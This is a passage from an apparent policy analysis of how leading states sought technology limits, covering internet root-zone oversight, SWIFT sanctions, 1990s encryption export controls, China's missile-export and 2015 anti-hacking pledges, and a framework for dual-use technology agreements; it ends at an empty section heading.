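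The dispute returned at an ITU conference in Dubai in December 2012, where governments met to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Russia, China and several Arab states circulated a proposal to give governments equal rights to manage internet names and numbers, but withdrew it. The final treaty contained an article on spam and came with a non-binding resolution on the internet's growth. The United States and most of its allies thought even this could help justify government control, and refused to sign. Of the 144 countries entitled to sign, 89 did so in Dubai. The signatories included Brazil and many African countries, so the demand for more government involvement did not come only from states that wanted to censor.

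### Snowden and the end of the American role

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed how the agency collected data from American internet companies and from cables. Although the surveillance did not involve the root zone, which contains no private messages, the disclosures made it harder for Washington to present itself as a neutral guardian of the internet. In October the heads of ICANN and other technical bodies called for a faster move to global oversight. *More than Names and Numbers?* (Lischewski 2022) attributes the later transfer of oversight largely to distrust of the United States after Snowden.

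In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up its role, but said it would not accept a plan that handed the role to governments or an intergovernmental organisation. Companies, engineers, campaigners and governments spent two years designing new ways to hold ICANN's board to account, including a power to remove it. Some Republicans in Congress opposed the transfer, and four states sued to stop it. A judge refused to intervene, and the contract expired on 30 September 2016.

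The Commerce Department also ended Verisign's root zone duties under their separate agreement, according to NTIA's *Verisign Cooperative Agreement*. Verisign still edits and publishes the file, now under contract to ICANN. Both organizations remain in the United States and subject to its laws, so a future government could try to pressure them, but it would no longer have a routine opportunity to withhold approval.

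The United States gave up a veto that was almost impossible to use in return for choosing what would replace it. Charles Evans Hughes made a similar trade in 1922 when he gave up Pacific bases he did not expect Congress to fund.

The UN General Assembly returned to internet governance in December 2025. Its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) keeps that governance "global and multi-stakeholder", meaning that companies, engineers and campaign groups take part alongside governments. It makes the Internet Governance Forum permanent, reaffirms "enhanced cooperation", and asks the Forum to set up a dialogue among governments that others can join. Afnic, which runs the French domain .fr, reports that objections shortly before the deadline put several dozen paragraphs of a draft in doubt. The Assembly's president had to intervene, but no country called a vote.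 Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* describes continuing tension between the multi-stakeholder model and state sovereignty, and gives 2035 as the date of the next review.

### What the control bought

The United States wanted to keep governments from running the naming system, and so far they do not run it. Its veto probably helped most in the early years, when ICANN was new and had few defenders. It is harder to credit the veto with the later success, because governments still did not take over the system in the nine years after Washington gave up the veto. Many other countries and companies preferred the existing arrangement, and everyone had a reason to keep using the same root.

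The United States also wanted governments to refrain from controlling what their citizens could do online, but its position in the naming system gave it almost no leverage over this. China can censor a foreign website without any change to the root zone. Its filtering system sends false answers when someone looks up a banned name, blocks numeric addresses, and cuts connections when it detects a banned name in the traffic. A 2019 Russian law requires internet providers to install equipment that lets the regulator filter traffic directly, and it provides for a national naming system. Vermeer suggests that designing the naming system differently early on might have made censorship harder, but engineers would have had to anticipate the problem while the design was still easy to change.

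China and Russia never promised to leave their networks open, so they broke no agreement by filtering them. The 2025 text stresses the importance of refraining from internet shutdowns but sets no penalty for a government that orders one.

Private control also limited the United States. Vermeer gives the example of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The task force refused an American request to change its protocols to make lawful surveillance easier, partly because it thought the change would harm security.

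### Ukraine asks ICANN to disconnect Russia

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, Fedorov (2022), Ukraine's deputy prime minister, asked ICANN to revoke the domains .ru, .рф and .su, temporarily or permanently. He also asked it to help revoke the security certificates of websites under those domains, and to shut down root servers in Moscow and Saint Petersburg. He said he would separately ask RIPE NCC, the body that allocates numeric addresses in Europe and the Middle East, to withdraw its Russian members' addresses.

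ICANN's chief executive refused Ukraine's request two days later (Marby, 2022). Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* quotes passages in which he wrote that ICANN had "no sanction-levying authority" and that acting alone against a country's domain would permanently damage trust in the system. RIPE NCC also refused.

The requested measures would have worked badly, so the refusal had a practical justification beyond caution. Groothuis, Woodcock, Osman and colleagues (2022) examined each measure in *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions*. They supported some sanctions on Russia's military and propaganda networks, and their group included a founding president of ICANN, so their objections did not simply come from a wish to stay out of the war.

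Removing .ru would have cut off its users, almost all of them civilians, from each other and from people abroad. The Russian military was unlikely to depend on foreign name servers. Closing the Russian root servers would have achieved nothing, since any name server can hold a copy of the root zone. Revoking certificates would have exposed bank customers to fraud, while the Russian government could easily have got new ones for its own sites from an issuer it controlled or influenced. An organisation that loses its numeric addresses can often keep using them, which may conflict with their use by whoever receives them next.

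Groothuis and colleagues also thought that Russia would immediately set up its own root and that other countries would follow. This is the main reason deletion from the root is so hard to use as a threat. Suspending access works as an enforcement tool if the target wants to return and can expect to be readmitted. Deleting a country from the root would give it, and every government that feared the same treatment, a reason to build a replacement. After that, the threat would be much weaker, and the United States would have damaged a network that earns its own companies a great deal of money.

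ICANN's contract with the US government had ended by 2022, so its refusal does not show what Washington would have done with the veto. A court case from before the transfer suggests Washington would have been reluctant to use it. People who had won judgments against Iran over terrorist attacks asked American courts to give them control of Iran's domain, .ir. The US government sided with ICANN and warned of devastating consequences for the internet. In 2016 an appeals court refused the request because of the harm to third parties.

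Groothuis and colleagues proposed a more precise tool, a public list of military and propaganda addresses that network operators could choose to block, as they already do with sources of spam. This would spare most civilians, but no single state could use the list as leverage, because the operators would decide whether to follow it.

### When control of a hub gives real power

Farrell and Newman make the best case that a state can use a central position in a network as a weapon. They argue that networks tend to become centralised because new users join the services that already have the most users. A state with legal authority over one of the resulting hubs can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The state also needs laws and agencies that let it do these things.

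Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. It had refused to share its records with governments in the 1990s, but after the attacks of September 2001 the US Treasury used subpoenas to get them. SWIFT found the subpoenas hard to resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In 2012 a US Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT if it continued to serve Iranian banks. The European Union then passed a regulation that forced SWIFT to disconnect them.

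Iran's foreign minister said in July 2015 that the nuclear deal would depend on the United States' willingness to lift sanctions, and restoring access to SWIFT became a key part of the agreement. SWIFT is a good example of a hub that helped produce a negotiated limit. But the United States left the deal in 2018 and again threatened SWIFT with sanctions, and SWIFT disconnected important Iranian banks despite the European Union's objections. Iran began to exceed the deal's enrichment limits the following year.

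Farrell and Newman find that the United States had more limited power over the internet. It could collect information, because so much traffic passed through American companies and data centres, but it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off. It had also committed itself to an open internet, which it thought would spread democracy and help American businesses. It had to avoid appearing to control the network so that it could persuade other governments not to do so.

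The analysis by Groothuis and colleagues suggests that different American laws would not have helped much. SWIFT can disconnect a single bank, which cannot easily replace on its own a service that all its partners use. ICANN can only remove a whole top-level domain, and the target can replace the root zone by copying a public file. Control of a hub is therefore most useful when a state can use it against a specific target that has no good substitute.

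Even exclusion from SWIFT has had less effect on a major power. In March 2022 the European Union had SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks. This did not end the war, but it still hurt Russia, whose domestic payment messaging system was a poor substitute for international payments. Russia had been building that system since 2014, when Western politicians first discussed cutting it off from SWIFT, and this preparation reduced the harm.

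### The attempt to limit encryption

The United States had less control over encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, encryption was mainly a tool of governments. Then academics with US government funding published public-key cryptography, which lets two strangers communicate securely without first meeting to exchange a secret key. The NSA feared losing the ability to read foreign messages. Vermeer recounts that the agency tried and failed to stop the funding, then warned an engineers' association that a conference on the subject would violate arms export rules. After a public outcry, the agency began talking to universities in 1979, and researchers accepted a limited review of their work.

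That understanding broke down as online commerce grew. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, while American companies wrote much of the software the world wanted. For most of the 1990s, these companies could freely export ordinary software only if its encryption keys were no longer than about 40 bits.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, used a machine that cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At about 90 billion keys a second, the machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds but would have needed about 10²⁰ years to try every 128-bit key. The export limit left foreign customers with protection that a modest company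 could break, let alone an intelligence agency.

The American government offered to approve stronger encryption products if an authorised body kept a spare key for investigators, an arrangement known as key escrow. Foreign buyers had little reason to want a product that the American government could unlock.

### Why Wassenaar did not close the gap

Washington also tried to get other suppliers to adopt similar limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that 33 countries, including Russia, formed in 1996 to coordinate exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods. In December 1998, after an American diplomatic campaign, the members agreed to control mass-market encryption software with keys longer than 64 bits.

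The Wassenaar Arrangement had weak terms. It is not a treaty, and each member decides for itself which exports to license. Its members exempted public-domain software, so programmers could still publish strong encryption free of charge. China, India and Israel did not belong. Some members also had little enthusiasm for restricting encryption, and in 1999 the German government declared its support for strong encryption.

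The nuclear suppliers had faced a similar temptation to undercut one another, but their problem was much easier. If each supplier independently had a 95% chance of keeping to a common limit, the chance that all of them would do so would be about 70% (0.95⁷) for the seven original members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but only 18% for the 33 Wassenaar members. One supplier's defection also matters more in software, because a company that sells a reprocessing plant supplies one customer after years of construction, while a programmer who posts a working program makes it permanently available to everyone. AI chips resemble nuclear equipment in this respect, but trained AI models are more like other software because they are files that people can copy.

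Strong encryption had already spread abroad in this way. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. Because the export rules did not cover printed books, his supporters later published the program's code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. Australian programmers wrote a free version of the encryption that web browsers used, using only published specifications from the United States. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

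American companies also turned against the policy because they were losing sales to these suppliers, while anyone determined to get strong encryption still could. Vermeer dates the start of the policy's decline to 1996, when the US National Research Council concluded that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Courts then began to treat program code as constitutionally protected speech. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export encryption of any strength to most customers after a single technical review, with exceptions for embargoed countries and some foreign governments. The Wassenaar members dropped the 64-bit limit on mass-market software later that year.

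The controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, as Vermeer accepts. Most people used whatever came with their browser, so a weak default kept many of them on weak encryption for years. This helped the NSA somewhat, but the people it most wanted to watch had the most reason to look for stronger encryption.

The restrictions also slowed the adoption of encryption inside the United States and left weaknesses that outlasted them. To serve foreign customers, engineers had built "export-grade" options into common standards, and many websites still supported them long after 2000. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick some browsers and websites into using these options and then break the encryption. Vermeer notes that export-grade encryption was also implicated in flaws, reported by researchers in 2023, in a radio standard that public safety services use around the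 world.

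## China's promises on missile exports and commercial hacking

The Wassenaar members could not stop countries outside their group from supplying encryption. The United States had already faced a similar problem in the late 1980s, when China began selling ballistic missiles in the Middle East. For more than a decade, Washington sought Chinese promises of restraint by threatening sanctions and offering satellite launches as a reward. In 2015 it threatened sanctions again, this time to get China to promise not to steal trade secrets by hacking.

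### What the missile regime covers

The United States and six allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Like the Wassenaar Arrangement, it is not a treaty and leaves licensing decisions to its members. Arms Control Today (2001) describes it as a voluntary group of 33 states that restricts exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and of their components. A simple nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kilograms. Members rarely approve exports of complete missiles in this class, but they judge parts and materials with civilian uses case by case.

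A missile flies further with a lighter warhead, so a range limit means little unless it specifies the warhead's weight. China said its M-11 missile could carry an 800-kilogram warhead 290 kilometres, and argued that this put it outside the rules. Suppose the missile weighs four tonnes at launch, half of it fuel. With a 500-kilogram warhead, its final speed would be about 12% higher, and because range grows roughly with the square of speed, it would fly about 365 kilometres. The United States judged the M-11 by its range with the lighter warhead and counted it as restricted.

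The regime also covers space launchers, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead across a continent. Launchers and long-range missiles both need powerful engines, light fuel tanks, accurate guidance and a way to drop spent stages. A missile also needs a heat shield to protect the warhead on its way down, but a country that can build a launcher already has most of the technology it needs. China developed its Long March 2 launcher from the DF-5, an intercontinental missile.

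The same organisations also sold both missiles and satellite launches. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, recounts how the Chinese government cut military orders in the 1980s and told its arms factories to earn their own money. The academy that built China's large rockets offered to launch foreign satellites, but by mid-1984 it had found no customers. It turned to the M-9, a 600-kilometre missile designed purely for export, and showed buyers a model in 1986 before finishing the design. American officials hoped that income from launches would reduce the need to sell missiles.

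### Satellites for missiles

In March 1988 American officials discovered that China had secretly sold about 30 DF-3 missiles to Saudi Arabia. The DF-3 had a range of 2,650 kilometres, and China had designed it to carry a nuclear warhead. The Saudis had gone to China after the US Congress refused to sell them F-15 fighters and short-range missiles.

The Reagan administration asked China to make no more such sales, but did not ask it to cancel this one. In September the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that the United States was ready to let American-made satellites fly on Chinese rockets. Carlucci reported that Deng had privately promised to sell no more intermediate-range missiles to the Middle East. Carlucci told reporters that he was "fully satisfied", though he had not established what "intermediate-range" meant.

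The reward was small compared with the Saudi deal. A Chinese launch cost the customer $15 million to $30 million, while the Saudis reportedly paid close to $3 billion, equal to the income from at least 100 launches. The Saudi money went to Poly-Technologies, a company with no launch business that was run by the army's General Staff. Launch income could matter more to the aerospace companies selling the M-9 and M-11.

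After the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the United States stopped issuing satellite licences and suspended most other cooperation. It had previously offered the licences as a reward, and could now offer to restore them. China's later pledges came from several rounds of such bargaining.

| Date | What China promised | What the United States gave | What China did next |
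|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988 | No more intermediate-range missiles for the Middle East | Permission to launch American satellites | Sought to sell M-9s to Syria and M-11s to Pakistan |
| December 1989 | No medium-range missiles for the Middle East beyond those already sold to Saudi Arabia | Permission to export three satellites | Sent Pakistan an M-11 training missile and launcher |
| November 1991, in writing by February 1992 | To follow the MTCR guidelines | An end to the sanctions of June 1991 | Cancelled the Syrian contract, but sent M-11 components to Pakistan |
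| October 1994 | No exports of complete missiles inherently able to cross the MTCR limits | An end to the sanctions of August 1993 | Stopped selling complete missiles of this class, but went on selling equipment and technology |
| June 1998 | No missile technology for Pakistan | A matching promise about India and Pakistan | Increased missile-related exports again |
| November 2000 | No help of any kind with nuclear-capable missiles, and published export rules | Waived sanctions and resumed satellite licensing | Published the rules in August 2002, after a company had sent more components to Pakistan |

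Washington had more than Chinese restraint in mind when it agreed to let China launch the satellites in the 1989 exchange. Medeiros notes that the Australian government had been lobbying it to allow the launches.

### What the M-11 promise meant

In mid-1991 the United States imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies over the M-11 missile, blocking new satellite licences and sales of fast computers. One of the companies, the China Great Wall Industry Corporation, also sold satellite launches. That November Secretary of State James Baker went to Beijing and offered to lift the sanctions if China accepted the MTCR rules.

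The two governments reached an agreement in the last hours of the visit but described it differently. Baker said China intended to adhere to the guidelines and that they covered the M-9 and M-11. The Chinese Foreign Ministry said that China "may consider observing" them. Congress did not want another spoken promise, so President George H. W. Bush asked the Chinese premier for a letter, which arrived in February 1992. Baker told Congress that the promise specifically included the M-11, but years later he acknowledged that it probably had not.

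Medeiros thinks the sanctions were critical to getting the 1991 promise, but that Chinese politics also mattered. Deng wanted foreign capital and technology to revive his economic reforms, and he was competing with conservatives who expected confrontation with the West. An agreement with Baker helped show that his approach worked. The same sanctions might have achieved much less against a government that did not want better relations.

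For most of 1992, China appeared to keep its word. Then in September, during an election campaign, Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan for $5.8 billion. In a 1982 agreement with China, the United States had said that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed recent levels and would gradually fall. Chinese officials began to argue that if Washington could interpret that promise loosely, Beijing could do the same with the missile rules.

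China then went ahead with M-11 transfers to Pakistan. The timing suggests retaliation, although the contract was older and the companies had their own reasons to deliver. Either way, the United States had weakened its position by straining a promise that mattered to China. A leading state that asks a rival to accept a limit must also keep related commitments that the rival values.

The Clinton administration imposed new sanctions in August 1993 for sales of M-11 components to Pakistan. When the United States lifted them in October 1994 in return for another promise, Wolfsthal (1994) wrote in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* that "history repeated itself." The new promise was clearer than the last because China agreed to judge missiles by their inherent capability rather than their advertised range, which closed the loophole for the M-11. But its commitment on exports covered only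 complete surface-to-surface missiles, which left room to argue about components.

### The last satellite bargain

China's missile exports increased again in the late 1990s. The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation*, written from the American side of the talks, places the increase after American arms sales to Taiwan. In 2000 the Clinton administration threatened sanctions, stopped licensing satellites for Chinese launch, and negotiated for most of the year.

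On 21 November China formally promised not to export missile components and technology restricted by the MTCR. *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) reports that Washington immediately agreed to resume processing satellite licences and dropped sanctions against China for earlier transfers to Pakistan and Iran, but imposed sanctions on the Pakistani and Iranian recipients. The State Department's spokesman said the same day that the transfers to Pakistan had included whole missiles, the most serious offence, according to CBS News' *China Arms Sanctions Dropped*.

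The State Department warned in a statement, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, that the waiver would not cover any future transfers. The next administration acted on that warning in September 2001, when it imposed two-year sanctions on a Chinese company for sending missile components to Pakistan's National Development Complex. The Congressional Research Service (2004) says that these sanctions effectively blocked satellite exports to China, as did sanctions imposed in 2003 on the arms company Norinco.

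By then the United States had little left to offer in satellite launches. In 1996 a Long March rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after lift-off, and American companies helped to investigate the failure. Critics in Congress said their advice could also improve Chinese missiles. Congress had satellites moved to the list of controlled munitions in 1999, which made the licences much harder to get. European manufacturers later built satellites without restricted American parts so that China could launch them. The American reward had depended on the same overlap between launchers and missiles that made Chinese exports worrying, and concern about that overlap helped to end it.

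### Why China kept some limits and not others

China stopped selling complete missiles of the restricted class. This was a significant change, because the M-9 contract with Syria was worth money and the missile was ready to sell. But Chinese companies kept selling parts and knowledge. The Congressional Research Service (2011) found that Chinese supplies had contributed to more ambiguous technical aid, longer-range missiles and buyers who were better able to make their own. A later edition, the Congressional Research Service's *China*, cites a State Department finding that in 2018 Chinese entities were still supplying restricted items to missile programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan.

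This resembles the naval competition of the 1920s, when governments that had capped their battleships built cruisers instead. A complete missile is easier to recognise than a machine tool or a batch of special steel, and harder for its seller to explain innocently. The 1994 promise was therefore strongest on the exports that Washington was most likely to detect.

Chinese officials also thought the rules were unfair. China had no part in writing them, and they restricted missiles, one of the few weapons it could sell competitively abroad, but not the strike aircraft that the United States sold in large numbers. Chinese strategists pointed out that aircraft could deliver nuclear weapons more effectively than missiles. The complaint was self-serving, since Chinese companies wanted the missile sales. But the only compensation Washington offered for the lost sales was satellite launch business,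 which it repeatedly withdrew.

Weak control over exporters was another problem, at least early on. China had no high-level body to review arms exports until September 1989, and senior military and arms-industry officials ran the one it created. Deng's son-in-law ran Poly-Technologies, an arms exporter. The government could sometimes blame a company for a breach, and foreigners could not easily tell whether officials had approved the sale, failed to stop it or deliberately ignored it.

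Each round of sanctions also let China bargain again, because it could make a transfer, be sanctioned, and then have the sanctions lifted in return for a promise about the next transfer. China did suffer some losses before the sanctions were lifted, and there is no good evidence that it planned its exports around this cycle. But the United States often forgave a broken promise in exchange for a new one, so China lost less by breaking its promises.

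### The hacking accord of September 2015

By the early 2010s American companies were complaining that hackers in China were stealing designs, business plans and negotiating positions. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant traced years of such theft to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The Chinese government denied it. Later that year the Snowden disclosures made it harder for the US government to complain about foreign hacking.

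American officials answered that they accepted governments stealing each other's secrets for national security, but that governments should not steal from foreign companies to help their own. Many Chinese officials saw little reason for this distinction. It suited the United States, whose companies had more technology worth stealing and whose intelligence agencies could continue most of their work.

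The Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with commercial hacking in May 2014, the first such case against foreign state personnel. In April 2015 President Barack Obama authorised sanctions on people and companies responsible for serious cyber attacks. That summer, news outlets reported that the administration was preparing to impose these sanctions on Chinese companies. A week before President Xi Jinping's state visit, Obama said the United States was preparing measures to show that it was more than "mildly upset". China sent its top security official to Washington for talks shortly before Xi arrived.

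On 25 September the two presidents announced an agreement. Under its central clause, neither government will "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" (Conventus Law, 2015). The clause covers trade secrets and confidential business information, but applies only to theft intended to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage.

Each condition narrowed what the accord covered. The accord did not prohibit spying on governments and armed forces, or stealing from an arms manufacturer for military purposes. It would not have prohibited a hack that the United States discovered earlier in 2015, which officials linked to China. The hackers had taken the personnel records of more than 21 million people from a US government agency. The accord also did not cover secrets that an employee carried out of the building, or hacking by private criminals without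 the government's knowledge.

The governments also promised timely replies to each other's requests for help with investigations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, officials were to meet twice a year to review how well this was working. The governments did not agree to any inspections or penalties.

The United States gave up very little. Xi got a state visit without new sanctions. At the press conference (White House, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015), Obama said his government did not engage in commercial cyber theft anyway. He also kept sanctions available for both past and future conduct, and said the question was whether words would be "followed by actions".

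### What FireEye counted

The best-known evidence on compliance is *Redline Drawn*, a report published in June 2016 by FireEye, the American security company that had bought Mandiant. It covers 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or worked in Chinese interests. FireEye found 262 cases since early 2013 in which one of these groups had broken into a victim's network. Of these, 182 involved networks in the United States and 80 involved networks elsewhere.

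FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) shows monthly intrusions falling by over 90%, from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. The number of active groups also fell, from 60 or 70 in 2013 to 13 that broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

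The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye saw a further drop shortly before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have arranged the drop to avoid bad publicity. Simply comparing the months before and after the accord would therefore credit the accord with much of the decline that came before it.

The figures came from FireEye's investigations for clients, the networks it monitored, and its security products. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Weedon, 2015) put FireEye's customers at 3,100 in 67 countries. This sample was large but not random, and it would miss hackers who moved to other targets or avoided FireEye's tools. Companies often took months to notice an intruder, so the totals for early 2016 were probably too low when FireEye published them, but late detection cannot easily explain a decline that started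 two years earlier. FireEye sold protection against these hackers, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the fall.

FireEye's count included break-ins of every kind, but the promise covered only theft for commercial advantage. In several of the later cases, FireEye did not see the intruders take anything. In others, they collected files on navigation software or on technology used in American military projects. Navigation data could be useful to both a Chinese company and the army. FireEye could seldom tell whether the purpose was commercial or military without seeing where the data went, so its count can show a change in activity but not whether China kept its promise.

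### Why the intrusions fell

The indictments fit the start of the decline best in timing. The Justice Department announced them in May 2014, a month after the high total that FCW reports. Hackers who had thought they were anonymous learned that investigators could name them. But the officers were in China, where the United States could not arrest them, and the charges concerned only one of many groups. The timing could be partly coincidence.

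The threat of sanctions became public in April 2015 and specific that August, too late to explain why the hacking began to decline. It may well explain why Xi agreed to the accord, and it may have contributed to the further drop before his visit.

Xi was also reorganising the army and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain, probably including soldiers who hacked companies for money. At the end of 2015 he put much of the army's cyber work under a new Strategic Support Force. The anti-corruption campaign began early enough that it could have contributed to the decline, but the new force was created too late to have started it. If the reforms were the main cause, Xi was promising tighter control over his own hackers, which he already partly wanted.

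Some of the activity had moved or become harder to see. One group replaced its best-known tools in late 2014 after a report exposed them, and added features to avoid detection. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016) cites a Kaspersky researcher who saw a surge of spying on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea by groups using Chinese-language tools. One of these groups appeared to have switched from the American energy industry to Russian government targets. But FireEye found no coordinated change of tactics across the 72 groups, which is evidence against Beijing having ordered them all to hide.

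FireEye concluded that the accord was "one point amongst dramatic changes" and named no single cause, which seems right. Pressure from Washington probably made the promise possible and added to the decline, but the data cannot separate its effect from the effect of Xi's reforms.

### Later findings of theft

The US government said the improvement did not last. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three people from a Chinese security company with hacking that included a theft from Trimble, an American navigation company, in January 2016, less than four months after the accord. The department did not accuse the Chinese government of ordering the theft, so the case alone did not prove a breach.

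The US Trade Representative concluded in March 2018 that China was still using hacking to obtain commercial secrets. That December, US prosecutors charged two men, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from more than 45 technology companies and from firms that managed other companies' networks. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said this violated the 2015 promise. China denied the accusation, and no court has tested the evidence because neither man has stood trial in the United States. The accusation is still much more direct than the one in the Trimble case, because it connects the hackers to a state agency.

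*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) argues that China accepts the benefits of agreements and uses state power to avoid enforcement. The renewed hacking and the missile components support part of that claim. But China also cancelled the Syrian contract and stopped selling complete missiles, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's view that China would join an AI agreement intending to cheat. The paper also cites Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's AI system in 2025 to attack about 30 organisations, including companies and government agencies. If the attribution is correct, the attacks show that state hacking has continued, but they would breach the 2015 promise only if their purpose was to help Chinese businesses.

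### Words, checks and threats

China's missile promise became clearer with repetition. By 1994 it included a numerical test for complete missiles that anyone could apply to a known design. The 2000 promise covered help of any kind, but this raised harder questions about ordinary machinery and materials. The hacking promise was precise from the beginning, but it depended on the thief's intention. The same theft could break the promise if it served an airliner manufacturer but not if it served an air force.

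China's promises on missile exports and commercial hacking did not provide for inspections. For missiles, the United States relied on satellites and spies, which could spot launchers well but had trouble identifying parts in a shipping container. Even good evidence did not guarantee an admission. In 1987 an American official showed the Chinese foreign minister satellite photographs of missiles leaving China and arriving in Iran, and the minister still denied the sale. Bad evidence also did damage. In 1993 Washington insisted that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. An inspection in Saudi Arabia found none, and Chinese officials remembered the incident. Hacking leaves traces in the victims' own networks, so private companies could do much of the checking, but they could rarely prove who had ordered the hacking or used the stolen information.

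The sanctions threat lasted longer in the missile case. American law required penalties for certain transfers unless the president waived them, and administrations of both parties imposed them for over a decade. After the hacking accord, Obama kept the sanctions order in force but did not use it against China for commercial theft. The regular talks lapsed under President Trump. In 2018 he imposed tariffs on Chinese goods over hacking, forced technology transfer, investment rules and other complaints. China could not have removed those tariffs by giving up hacking alone, so they gave it little reason to return to its 2015 promise.

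## What studies of many technologies find

Single cases cannot settle whether a lead helps a state win arms limits, because people can pick the ones that support their view. Those who think a lead helps can cite the battleship treaty of 1922, while doubters can cite the Baruch Plan. To avoid this problem, political scientists have compared many technologies, agreements or countries at once. They have learned a fair amount about which technologies governments manage to limit, but much less about how much a lead helps.

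### Two ways in which technologies differ

Vaynman and Volpe make the most direct comparison of dual-use technologies. The label "dual-use" covers both an armoured car and a nuclear reactor, so they replace it with two measures, distinguishability and integration.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, whether the military and civilian versions come from the same development process, whether governments deploy them differently, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations looks the same as one that enriches it for bombs.

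Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses score high. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ. Armies use artillery widely, for example, but civilians use it for little except avalanche control.

Low distinguishability makes cheating harder to detect, so the parties need better intelligence or closer inspection. High integration makes inspection more dangerous. Suppose two countries ban armed drones and let each other inspect civilian drone factories. Inspectors could learn about weaknesses in the inspected country's other military drones, estimate how many drones it could build in a war, and copy the power systems of its commercial models. Coe and Vaynman had already argued that inspection can reveal secrets, and this work traces part of that danger to the technology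 itself.

Vaynman and Volpe expect few obstacles to an agreement when a technology has few uses and its military uses are easy to distinguish from its civilian ones. If the military uses are hard to distinguish but the technology has few uses, states will need intrusive inspections and can usually tolerate them. If they are easy to distinguish but the technology has many uses, states will watch from outside or restrict where inspectors can go. A technology that has many uses and whose military uses are hard to distinguish falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", where states need close inspection but consider it too risky.

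### Reactors, satellites and software

Nuclear reactors and fuel plants are hard to distinguish from parts of a weapons programme, but they have few uses, so inspecting them reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal secrets from their nuclear industry, but not from other industries. They also saw that inspections could convince Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb, which would give it less reason to attack. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps to explain why states accepted intrusive inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

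The danger of inspection also depends on who is inspecting. Stalin in 1946 and Saddam Hussein in the 1990s both had reason to fear that inspections would help an attacker, even though Vaynman and Volpe score nuclear technology as low in integration throughout the period since 1945. The NPT requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, so its success is weak evidence of what a leading state and a rival would accept from each other.

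Satellites became harder to limit by treaty after the 1960s. In that decade American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no verification provisions. Spacecraft later became better at manoeuvring and docking, and one that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Armed forces and companies also came to depend on satellites. The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989, all of which failed. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that it was not one.

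The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II missile treaty in June 1979, while their anti-satellite talks were making no progress, and the INF Treaty in 1987, so hostility between them cannot fully explain the lack of an anti-satellite agreement. President Reagan's administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections would expose sensitive information. But it also wanted to develop missile defences in space, which a ban could have obstructed. This gave it a reason to call a ban unverifiable, which makes it harder to tell how much verification problems hindered the later talks.

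Vaynman and Volpe place cyber weapons in the dead zone and expect AI to end up there too. Their data exclude technologies that only support weapons, such as encryption, as well as components such as microprocessors and methods of manufacture. They argue that including these would have made their results look stronger, since no international agreement limits them, but the Wassenaar members' 1998 limit on encryption exports is at least a partial exception. Because microprocessors are excluded, the data contain no direct precedent for an agreement on chips.

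### What the data show

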